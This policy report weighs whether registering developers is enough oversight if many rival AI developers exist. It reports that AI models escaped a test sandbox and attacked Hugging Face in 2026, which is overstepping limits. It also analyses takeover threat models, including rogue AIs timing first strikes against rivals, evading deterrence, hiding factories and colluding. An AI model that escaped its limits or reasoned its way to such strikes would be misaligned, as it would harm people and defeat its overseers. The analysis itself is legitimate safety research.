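# Would Registration Be Enough Oversight in a World of Many Rival AI Developers?

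## The claim and the six assumptions behind it

Governments are still deciding how closely to supervise the companies that train the most powerful AI systems. One optimistic position is that if many developers have similar strength, and the people who protect computer networks, hospitals and food supplies have capable AI of their own, no single AI system that escapes human control can overpower everyone else. On this view, a government needs little more than a register of who builds the strongest models, and can do without licences, resident inspectors and bans.

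In this debate, a rogue AI is a system that pursues goals its developer and users did not authorise and resists or escapes their control. The usual example dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet access. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* recounts how the models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The columnist doubts that "rogue" is the right word, because the models were still working on the hacking problem OpenAI had set them. The distinction matters less for oversight, because someone has to stop a system that ignores its limits, whatever its goal.

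A world is multipolar when several AI developers or systems have roughly comparable power, and unipolar when one of them can override all the others. The market of August 2025 was multipolar, with five large American companies repeatedly overtaking one another. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, places the two at opposite ends of a scale. The unipolar extreme is a single superintelligent system under one global authority, which keeps order through strict surveillance. A few governments, each with its own national AI project, would fall in between.

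Registration requires developers to tell an authority who they are and which models they build, but not to get its permission. Licensing requires them to get permission before building or releasing a model, and the authority can refuse or withdraw it. American drone rules contain both duties. The owner of a small drone registers it by giving the Federal Aviation Administration a name and address, while anyone who wants to fly one commercially must first pass the agency's test. Neither duty stopped the industry from growing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots both rose quickly after the agency set clear rules in 2016.

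Invasive controls go beyond registration by subjecting development itself to inspection, monitoring or a veto. The simplest example is an official who works inside the laboratory and can halt a training run.

### The argument step by step

- P1. Several developers build AI systems of roughly equal strength, and they will go on doing so.
- P2. A rogue AI can do irreversible harm on a large scale only if it overpowers its rivals and the defenders before they respond.
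- P3. Rivals and defenders with AI of similar strength will notice a rogue system and stop it first.
- C1. So rivals and defenders will contain any rogue AI.
- P4. A government that can rely on this containment needs only to know who the developers are, so that it can find the responsible one when something goes wrong.
- P5. A register supplies that knowledge cheaply, while licences and inspections cost far more and could drive out the smaller rivals on whom containment depends.
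- C2. So registration is enough.

C1, the containment claim, is a prediction about AI systems and the people who defend against them. C2, the registration claim, is advice to governments, and it does not follow from C1 alone. Suppose containment works, but only because a government pays hospitals to repair their software, compels developers to publish safety tests and stops one company from buying up most of the world's chips. Rivals would then contain rogue systems, but the government would have to do much more than keep a register. P4 holds only if the conditions for containment last without a government maintaining them.

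P2 has its own weakness, because a rogue system does not have to win to do catastrophic harm. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people even if rival AIs took only a day to shut down the system that designed it.

No writer discussed below defends every step. The full argument is reconstructed from the work of people who hold different parts of it, and several of them would reject the rest.

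### The six assumptions

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, all of which have to hold together.

1. Rivals stay close. The lag, which is the time by which the second-strongest developer trails the strongest, has to be short compared with the speed at which the leader improves. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in an essay of January 2026, states the condition for a runaway leader: its capability must double in much less time than the lag. If a leader doubles its capability every three months and its nearest rival trails by three months, the leader is twice as strong. If it doubles every week, the same lag makes it about 8,000 times as strong. Nobody has an agreed unit for capability, so the figures only illustrate how much the doubling time matters. Such speed would require recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which speed it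 up again. Millidge thinks weekly doubling unlikely while a successor model takes three to six months to train. He adds that rivals need not match the leader one by one, since a coalition can hold back a leader that would beat any member alone.

2. Rogue systems escalate slowly enough for people to notice and answer. Escalation is the growth of a rogue system's reach, from its first unauthorised act to harm that nobody can undo. Someone has to detect the system, find out where it runs, decide what to do and do it, and all of this has to take less time than the escalation. Equal strength is no help against a system that does its damage within the hour.

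3. Defence is at least as easy as attack in every field that could end in catastrophe. The word "every" makes this a strong assumption, because a well-protected power grid does nothing to stop a virus. Millidge makes containment conditional on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much easier or harder it is to attack in a given field than to defend. Where attack is much easier, he expects that a single misaligned system could do immense damage or simply take over.

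4. Enough of the rival AIs are trustworthy, and they do not fail together or collude. Millidge compares a population of AIs with human society, which copes with its criminals because most people cooperate. The comparison breaks down if the members share a flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one weakness was present on a vast number of machines, and rival models that learn from similar data by similar methods could share weaknesses too. Collusion is a separate danger. Millidge suggests in a footnote that leading AIs might escape a stalemate by agreeing to divide resources according to their strength. Such a bargain need not leave anything for people.

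5. Defenders have capable AI, legal authority and a motive to act. A company that spots a rival's runaway system on a stranger's servers has, in most countries, no right to break in and delete it. It may also see little reason to spend money on the problem while the harm falls on somebody else.

6. Every dangerous developer is on the register or too weak to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor object to licensing on the ground that malicious actors can simply ignore it, and the same actors can ignore a duty to register.

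Assumptions 1 and 6 are in tension. When the knowledge and computing power for strong models spread widely, rivals can keep up more easily, but a registrar has more developers to find. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, increase this tension. They help defenders and rivals, but a person who downloads and alters one may never appear on any list of developers.

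### Who argues for containment

The simplest support for P1 comes from the market. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House special adviser on AI and crypto according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), published a post that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks observed that the leading models clustered around similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought impossible if one of them had entered a rapid take-off. He quoted Balaji Srinivasan, who expects a balance of power among many combinations of humans and AI instead of one dominant system. Sacks warned that the situation could change, and his post does not mention registration. The clustering is also weaker evidence than he thought because, as Millidge notes despite leaning the same way, the theory of a single eventual winner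 predicts exactly this kind of close race beforehand.

In a 2024 interview with TIME, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, described how containment would work. Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, asked him what would happen if someone with the urge to dominate built that goal into an AI. LeCun replied that "smarter, good AIs" would take the bad one down, as police or armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy a gun anywhere and the police still hold the legal monopoly. His analogy requires that the good AIs be smarter than the bad one, which is more than rough equality, and that somebody have the legal standing of a police force.

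LeCun's optimism rests mostly on other grounds. He told Perrigo that AI systems will not want to dominate, because people set their goals. After the breakouts of 2026 he repeated to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, his reason was that the agents had followed their operators' instructions inside poorly secured sandboxes, and that better engineering would have prevented the incidents. If he is right, prevention depends on the developer, and rivals matter little. But someone would still have to make sure that developers build better sandboxes, which a register of names does not do.

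Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets out the conditions for containment more fully. He favours defensive acceleration, a policy of speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power". In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that everyone else's defences would improve alongside the leading AI. He concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he relies on assumption 1.

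Buterin's policies go well beyond a register. He wants slower progress towards superintelligent AI and rules that make AI laboratories more transparent. He also thinks some form of treaty on the most advanced hardware is the least intrusive and most robust way to slow down, although this report counts monitoring chips as an invasive control. He sees military-adjacent actors as the main source of risk and expects them to press for exemptions from any treaty. If they also won an exemption from a register, assumption 6 would fail for the developers who worry him most.

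Millidge's own argument for a world of many AIs is that researchers could learn from their mistakes. If one system ends up in control of everything, its makers get only one attempt at alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that people would endorse, and a failure is permanent. With many AIs of similar power, a flawed model does limited damage and better ones soon replace it. He argues that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to design a method for GPT-4 without having seen it or its precursors. A few years of trial and error on earlier models produced techniques that worked reasonably well. Millidge adds that racing would matter less in a world of many AIs, because a developer who arrives a few months late loses little more than some market share.

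This argument depends on failures being contained. Engineers learn from a failed attempt only if they survive it, and the mistakes of GPT-4's predecessors did little harm. More attempts also bring more failures. If each of twenty AI systems independently has a 5 per cent chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. People in a world of many AIs should therefore expect rogue systems and be ready to stop them.

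Millidge accepts that his preferred world has dangers. Competition may favour AIs that devote no resources to helping people, because they grow faster than AIs that help. Safeguards strong enough to stop a bad AI from taking over would also stop a good AI from removing its bad rivals. He leaves open whether many AIs are safer than one. The Foresight Institute's essay lists the dangers of a unipolar world, including permanently fixed values, a single point of failure and pre-emptive attacks by frightened rival powers. But it also warns that a multipolar world could put civilisation-threatening weapons within reach of many actors, and it concludes only that multipolar paths deserve more study.

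### Who argues for light oversight

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the registration claim, and they do so without relying on the containment claim. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they oppose "extraordinary" interventions, meaning those that restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people other than the wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. Requiring a licence for every model release fits the first two descriptions, but a register barely fits any of them, since a legislature can create one through normal lawmaking and it stops nobody from building anything.

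They also doubt that licensing could work. Nuclear inspectors could guard enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, but AI has no equivalent, and adversaries can match the leading models within months. A government would have to restrict open-weight models and even ordinary paid access to capable models to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation.

Yet they ask for much more than a list of developers. Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. It includes AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, and rewards for people who report software flaws. They also support transparency and auditing requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and they stress that defences need public money and planning. Their reason for welcoming many developers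 also differs from the optimist's. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting competition might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they cautiously recommend it because they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. In the reconstructed argument, rogue AI is a serious threat and competition is the protection against it.

Some optimists want less than a register. *Keep Open Source Free*, a letter from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes regulating applications, such as a medical device, from regulating the underlying models. It treats the European Union's "onerous reporting requirements" on model developers as a mistake. LeCun, whom the letter cites as an ally, told Fortune that he fears regulatory capture more than extinction, because dominant companies could shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out. That worry supports P5. It applies most strongly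 to licences, because a large company can bear their costs more easily than a small one.

Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. In *Even After an AI Cyberattack*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) reports that Delangue thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. A month earlier, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, he had called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, but had not gone as far as supporting a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or shut down a model. Delangue thus accepts a duty to report what went wrong, which registration alone would not impose.

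In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A law that only required developers to register would be the most limited version of this approach.

The policy researcher Helen Toner accepts much of the case against restricting who may have powerful AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she notes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. But she criticises open-source advocates who think this settles the matter, because the danger of catastrophic misuse remains. She proposes building defences during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the interval before a dangerous capability becomes cheap.

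## Models of a contest between an attacking AI and its rivals

Whether rivals can contain a rogue AI depends heavily on timing. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled a race between an AI trying to disable its rivals and the rivals trying to protect themselves. Their paper circulated as a draft for comment and does not seem to have appeared in a journal. The model treats two of the six assumptions, short lags and workable defences, as quantities that a reader can vary.

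Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that people would be safer among many superintelligent AIs than under one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on people's side, and people could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The two philosophers concede that long wars among the AIs could harm people as bystanders, so the advantage depends on such wars being rare. It also depends on the AIs not all sharing the same flaw.

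### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model covers AIs that plan strategically and seek power. It has four quantities, each a length of time:

- Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time separates the start of the leader's takeoff from the start of its rival's.
- Attack time is how long the leader needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
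- Defence time is how long the rival needs, after its own takeoff, to prepare a defence.

An attack permanently disables any rival that has no defence ready, and a finished defence stops every attack. If the clock starts when the leader's takeoff begins, the leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The rival is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The leader therefore wins outright when

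takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is the same on both sides, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence

Suppose the rival trails by seven weeks and needs four weeks to prepare its defence. The defence is ready eleven weeks after the leader's takeoff ends, so the leader's attack must finish within eleven weeks. A ten-week attack therefore succeeds, even though the defence takes only four weeks to prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that this favours the attacker, because the defender has to make up for its late start as well as prepare. If the attack takes less than seven weeks, the rival loses before it can start preparing.

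### What happens when takeoff times differ

It is surprising that takeoff time drops out, because many arguments about AI risk depend on how suddenly AI systems improve. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein contrast their result with an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which two projects each need a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one is six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, and most of the gains come in the last three. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast stage. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to disable all its rivals before they can respond.

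In the simple model, the shape of this curve does not affect the outcome, because it changes neither the lag nor the time an attack or a defence takes. But this result assumes that these times determine the outcome with certainty. If an attack's chance of success depends on how capable the two sides are when it happens, Bostrom's curve does matter, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept.

They also assume that every AI has the same takeoff time. Without that assumption the takeoff terms no longer cancel, and the condition becomes

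attack < lag + defence + (rival's takeoff − leader's takeoff)

If the leader in the earlier example needs five weeks for its takeoff and the rival needs eight, the leader has fourteen weeks to finish its attack instead of eleven. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a reason to expect such a gap. An AI that must respect human goals works under extra constraints and may be slightly less capable than one that need not, a handicap they call an alignment tax. In a contest between a rogue system and well-behaved rivals, the rivals would have this handicap.

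### From guesses to probabilities

Nobody knows the true times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show two ways to work with guesses. The simpler one needs only an opinion about which time is the longest. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, which is true in four of the six possible orders of length. Someone who expects a lag of months, an attack of days and a defence that takes half as long as the attack might assign those four orders a combined probability of 0.92, which is then a lower bound on the leader's chance of winning outright. The true chance could be higher because the leader can also win when the attack is the longest, as it did with the ten-week attack.

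The other method models each time as a normal distribution and calculates how often the attack finishes first. The first two rows below are Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, and the last two apply their formula to longer lags. All times are in the same unit, such as days, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader wins outright |
|---|---|---|---|
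| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | about 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |
| 25 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.32 |
| 30 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.75 |

Doubling the lag from 15 to 30 raises the leader's chance from almost zero to three in four, so a disagreement about whether a lead of six months, for example, is large can decide the answer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards high estimates of both lag and defence time. They argue that small investments in cybersecurity favour attackers, and that a sudden jump in capability could leave the second developer far behind. But they offer no measurements of any of the three times, so their estimates are guesses.

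### Which of these times a register could change

Registration could most plausibly shorten defence time. If a new entry prompts officials to warn hospitals, set up contacts with laboratories and pay for software repairs, defenders might need two weeks instead of four, which would shrink the leader's window from eleven weeks to nine. If nobody acts on the register, the window stays at eleven weeks. Even an instant defence would leave a window of seven weeks, because the rival in the model can do nothing before its own takeoff ends.

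People do not have to wait that long, since they can strengthen their systems before a rival AI is ready to help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this a defence head start and single out tools that find and repair software flaws automatically. Each week of head start shortens the leader's window by a week, so it matters when a developer has to register. A duty to register before training begins would give officials some warning, but registration at release would give them none of a system that escapes during testing.

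Registration does not lengthen attack time, the time a rogue system needs to attack its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting the resources available to every project, which would slow research and give people more time to respond. To do that, a government would have to control something like computing power, which goes far beyond registering developers.

A badly designed register might even lengthen the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect lags to shrink as more projects fill the gaps between levels of capability. A duty that takes a small developer a few hours would not change the number of projects, but one that requires a legal department could drive some developers out. The two philosophers also argue that more projects make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AI, and harder to find and disable such systems. They conclude that having more projects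 may not make people safer overall.

### When a lead grows

The lag in the Lag-Attack-Defence model is a length of time, but a seven-week lead can be trivial or overwhelming depending on how fast AI improves. Millidge therefore measures the lag against the leader's doubling time. If both developers double their capability every T weeks and the rival trails by L weeks, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable. With a seven-week lag, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable if T is fourteen and 128 times as capable if T is one.

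That ratio stays the same as long as both keep the same pace. The leader pulls further ahead in relative terms only if its doublings get faster, and the rival catches up if they get slower. Millidge suspects that they would get slower, since current methods need ever more training resources for equal gains, and chips and electricity take months or years to obtain. He is not confident, because developers can change the software around a model much faster than they can train a new one, and future AIs might learn new skills without retraining.

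The same formula shows when a coalition of rivals could hold the leader back. If capabilities simply added up, four equal rivals could together match a leader up to two doublings ahead of each of them, because 2² = 4. But capabilities may not add up this way, since four systems that all overlook the same software flaw are no better at finding it than one.

Faster AI can also help the leader even if the lag stays the same. Suppose an attack takes sixteen weeks, a defence takes four, and the lag is seven. The attack fails because the rivals' defence is ready after eleven weeks. Now suppose AIs on both sides work four times as fast, but the lag stays at seven weeks because it depends on chips and training runs. The attack takes four weeks and the defence one, so the leader wins because the rivals' defence isn't ready until week eight. Equal improvements on both sides can therefore make a safe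 situation dangerous, unless the lag shrinks too.

### Deterrence by detection

In the simple model, the leader attacks whenever it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend their model to include the losses a failed attacker could face, such as retaliation or the end of its trade with other AIs. A more cautious AI might hold back if these losses were large enough. If an AI has nothing to lose by failing and gains from winning, it will attack however small its chances are.

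Cryptographers have studied a similar problem in secure multiparty computation, where several people who distrust one another calculate a joint result without revealing their private data. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell consider participants who will cheat if they expect to get away with it, but do not want to be caught. Their protocols guarantee that honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic two-person protocol, one person prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it. A cheat who rigs one copy has an even chance of being caught. Using ten copies raises the deterrence factor to nine in ten, but a cheat who is not caught still succeeds.

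The threshold at which such a risk deters someone is easy to derive. Suppose that an attacker gains 10 if nobody detects the attack and loses 100 if somebody does. If p is the probability of detection, the attacker can expect

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 100 = 10 − 110p

This falls to zero when p is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. Above that, attacking has a negative expected payoff. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty, so heavy penalties can make up for poor detection.

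The advantage this gives defenders is sometimes called the attacker's dilemma. Defenders need to notice only one step of an operation, so an attacker has to stay hidden through all of them. If each of thirty steps independently carries a 5 per cent risk of detection, the chance that defenders notice at least one is about 79 per cent. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich argued similarly in 2009 that bigger intrusions are more likely to attract attention.

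A rogue AI may be harder to deter. If it values winning at 10,000 and the penalty is still 100, only a detection rate above 99 per cent will deter it. The penalty may also be small. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month loses little by being shut down today. Registration helps a government fine the right developer, which may persuade the company to build better safeguards. But the company pays the fine, so the fine gives the AI a reason to behave only if the AI cares what happens to the company.

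Defenders also have to know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a paper prompted by cyberwarfare, analyses a defender who receives an unreliable signal about which of several attackers is responsible and wants to punish only the guilty one. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, which then become more aggressive too. In this model, fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, and so does better detection if the culprit remains equally hard to identify, but not every improvement in attribution helps. A register would list suspects without showing whose model carried out an attack, and an unregistered developer would benefit from any suspicion that falls on the registered ones.

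### When the first strike removes the punishers

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argues that deterrence fails if an attacker can destroy everyone who might punish it. His scenario starts with AIs that obey their owners, but the reasoning also applies to AIs that act for themselves. As more people control AIs capable of recursive self-improvement, someone will eventually tell one to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever strikes first will probably win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, played once by a growing number of players.

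His objection changes the threshold calculation, because a penalty now requires both that someone detects the attack and that someone able to punish it survives. If a first strike disables all the punishers 95 times out of 100, even certain detection leaves the attacker with an expected gain of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The Lag-Attack-Defence model estimates this same chance of survival. In the second row of the table, the rival survives about 99.7 per cent of attacks, so the threat of punishment is credible, but in the first row it almost never survives. Deterrence therefore works only where the rivals were already likely to withstand an attack.

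Herd adds that a superintelligent AI might put factories underground or in space, where its rivals could not watch them. A register would not reveal these factories. One way he considers to prevent such a takeover is for a coalition of cooperating AIs to surveil the whole world, which is far more than light oversight.

One critic objected that Herd's premises conflict. If the first attack wins, the first owner of such an AI could use it to stop anyone else from building one, and a contest among many owners would never begin. Herd answered that an attack can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so an owner may put it off until others have the same power. Other readers doubted that attackers have such a large advantage in fields other than biotechnology. Herd thinks that a handful of AIs under a few governments could coexist for a while, though not indefinitely.

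Herd's scenario gets more dangerous as the number of players grows, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that extra rivals discourage attacks. An example shows how extra rivals can make attacking the better choice. Suppose an AI values peaceful coexistence at 60, sole victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and a first strike has an even chance of success. Striking is worth 50. Waiting is worth 60 multiplied by the chance that nobody else strikes, so it is better only while the risk of attack from others is below one in six. If each rival independently has a 2 per cent chance of striking, waiting is better with nine rivals and attacking is better with ten.

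This example leaves out defence and fixes the chance of victory at one in two, however many rivals there are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model changes both assumptions. An AI can prepare a defence, which becomes more valuable as potential attackers multiply, and an attacker has to beat all its rivals at once. If it has an 80 per cent chance against each rival, its chance of beating five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, provided that the results are independent. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an effective defence exists.

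Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also find that an AI is less likely to attack if it does not know whether it is the leader. If it is behind, a stronger rival may destroy it while it prepares its attack, so defence is the safer choice. A public register that listed every developer's models with their computing power and test results could therefore make an attack more likely, because it would help an AI work out whether it was ahead. A register that listed only names would reveal much less.

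In international politics, better information often helps rivals bargain instead of fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs will not bargain, because a weaker AI that made concessions could not trust the stronger one to keep its promise. They accept that valuable trade could give the stronger AI a reason to keep an agreement, which would make it more likely that several AIs survive.

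### How investment shifts the balance

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) is relevant to whether stronger AI on both sides makes defending easier. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their cyberattack model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a system has N flaws and that each side finds flaws at random. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to hold

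A × (N − D) / N

zero days. With 100 flaws, if each side finds ten, the attacker can expect nine that the defender missed. If each finds fifty, the attacker has twenty-five. If each finds ninety, the number falls back to nine, and when the defender finds all hundred it is zero. At low levels of effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more openings. At high levels the defender has found nearly everything.

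Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. The defender must be able to hold any weak point it fully covers. With enough investment, it must be able to cover every weak point. At lower levels of investment, some gaps must remain for the attacker to exploit. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail unless it gets through somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second of these conditions, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If each interceptor stops half the missiles it is fired at, five missiles get through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and fifty get through when a hundred face a hundred. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later work, so their result does not support the assumption that defence keeps up in biology, where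 the worst outcomes may occur.

For software, the result supports the optimists in the long run if defenders become able to find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. The short run is less clear, because better search tools could help attackers first. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that different automated tools may find the same flaws, which favours defenders. Similarity between AI systems could help defenders in this way, even if shared weaknesses make the systems fail together. The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but a hospital that takes three months to install a repair is still exposed during that time.

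Moving the balance towards defence does not always help, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one, because they then need expensive arms to deter each other and the wars that still happen are large. When attackers have a big advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. A shorter, cheaper war is little comfort if the attacker is an AI whose first victory could be permanent. But for two AI powers that can both survive a war, the model suggests that strengthening defence only partway could leave them worse off than before.

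### What the models leave out

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) describes how the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. This makes it hard to represent the ease of defence in these models with a single figure. A rogue system would choose which field to attack in, so an average across fields would make containment look easier than it is.

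Another limitation is that the Lag-Attack-Defence model describes fights between AIs, while much of the containment argument concerns people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the model fits a conflict between an AI and humanity, because people have no takeoff and the lag has no natural meaning for them. They expect such a conflict to resemble a conventional war more than a single decisive cyberattack. They also count an outcome as multipolar if more than one AI survives, no matter how many people a defeated rogue system has killed.

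The model's result depends on three times, and researchers have direct evidence mainly about the lag, which they can estimate by comparing released AI systems. They cannot observe how long a superintelligent AI would need to disable a rival, or how long the rival would need to prepare, because no such AI exists. The 0.92 lower bound follows from the beliefs that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose for their example. A reader who expects attacks to take months and defences to take days would get a figure close to zero from the same model, provided that the lag is short.

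## Arguments from imagined takeovers and from history

Nobody can time an attack by an AI that does not yet exist, so much of the dispute over containment is about imagined takeovers. The best-known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Lifland and colleagues in April 2025. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. In the worse of the two endings, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to people, and an AI named Consensus-1 comes to run the world. It covers the land with factories and solar panels, and in 2030 it kills almost everybody with biological weapons that spread unnoticed.

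### Buterin's case for the defenders

In a July 2025 reply, Buterin accepts the scenario's assumptions about technology but asks why only one side gets to use it. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn farmland into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

Buterin starts with infection. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut this number fourfold, that telling infected people at once so they can isolate themselves could cut it threefold, and that even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, together they would cut the number by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, which is within his range of 10 to 20.

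An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. The usual estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, are 12 to 18 people per patient, so an 18-fold cut brings even the highest estimate down to one. A tenfold cut would leave 1.2 to 1.8, and measles could still spread among people without immunity. Buterin's claim that these measures would stop even measles therefore holds only in the upper part of his range, although he thinks the theoretical limits are far better. It also holds only if nearly everyone adopts the measures. If half of all infections happen in places that never install clean air, the fourfold cut from clean air shrinks to 1.6-fold, because 0.5 + 0.5/4 is 0.625, and the combined cut falls from 18-fold to about 7-fold.

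Buterin thinks a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. He accepts that his measures would not stop some of the weapons in the scenario, such as tiny armed drones, though he doubts that those could win so suddenly.

He also lists three preconditions, without which the measures would protect only a few hobbyists:

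1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences and switch them off at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks governments might all depend on one supplier, or they might choose a mixture of local and open-source technology. A register of AI developers would leave that choice to governments.

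On hacking, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, because software companies will run the best bug-finding AIs on their own code before releasing it. This agrees with the long-run result in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Like them, he expects attackers to benefit at first if only attackers have such a tool. His evidence is thin, consisting of a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code that he took from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. He admits that cybersecurity experts are mostly less optimistic. He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence is weaker than the scenario assumes. That is a fair point against the scenario, but it loses its force if all the copies work for the attacker.

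To counter mass persuasion, he proposes that people use their own AIs, running on their own devices, to spot manipulation. He concedes that universal adoption is unlikely within the scenario's few years, but hopes that at least politicians, civil servants and key programmers will have such tools.

Buterin concedes that all of this assumes no single actor gets far ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described the worst case as a sudden leap. Whoever first found some great improvement in computing or algorithms could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else did.

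### Whether six months is a long lead

Kokotajlo answered Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a thread on the online forum LessWrong that other researchers joined. He agrees that careful preparation could stop any particular route to a takeover if a rival company had a friendly superintelligence to help it prepare. But he expects there to be no such rival. He imagines the leading companies spending 2028 buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors, so that the cures for cancer and ageing would all come from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs. He therefore sees no contradiction between fast medical progress and weak defences.

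Kokotajlo also fears that if the trustworthy AIs trail the misaligned one by six months during a rapid take-off, they will lose, perhaps to a strategy they never thought of. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would still need an aligned AI. He thinks this unlikely, because making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. On this view, the optimist's assumption that rivals will stay close to the leader conflicts with the assumption that some of them will have trustworthy AIs, because the most careful developers fall behind.

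Tom Davidson, another AI researcher in the thread, replied that a delay of six months is tolerable because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, and so would a takeover. Under the previous section's condition for a decisive lead, slow construction helps the defenders only if defences are quicker to build than armies. Suppose a takeover requires three years of building robots and factories. A rival that starts six months late survives if its defence takes less than two and a half years to build, but loses if the defence also takes three years.

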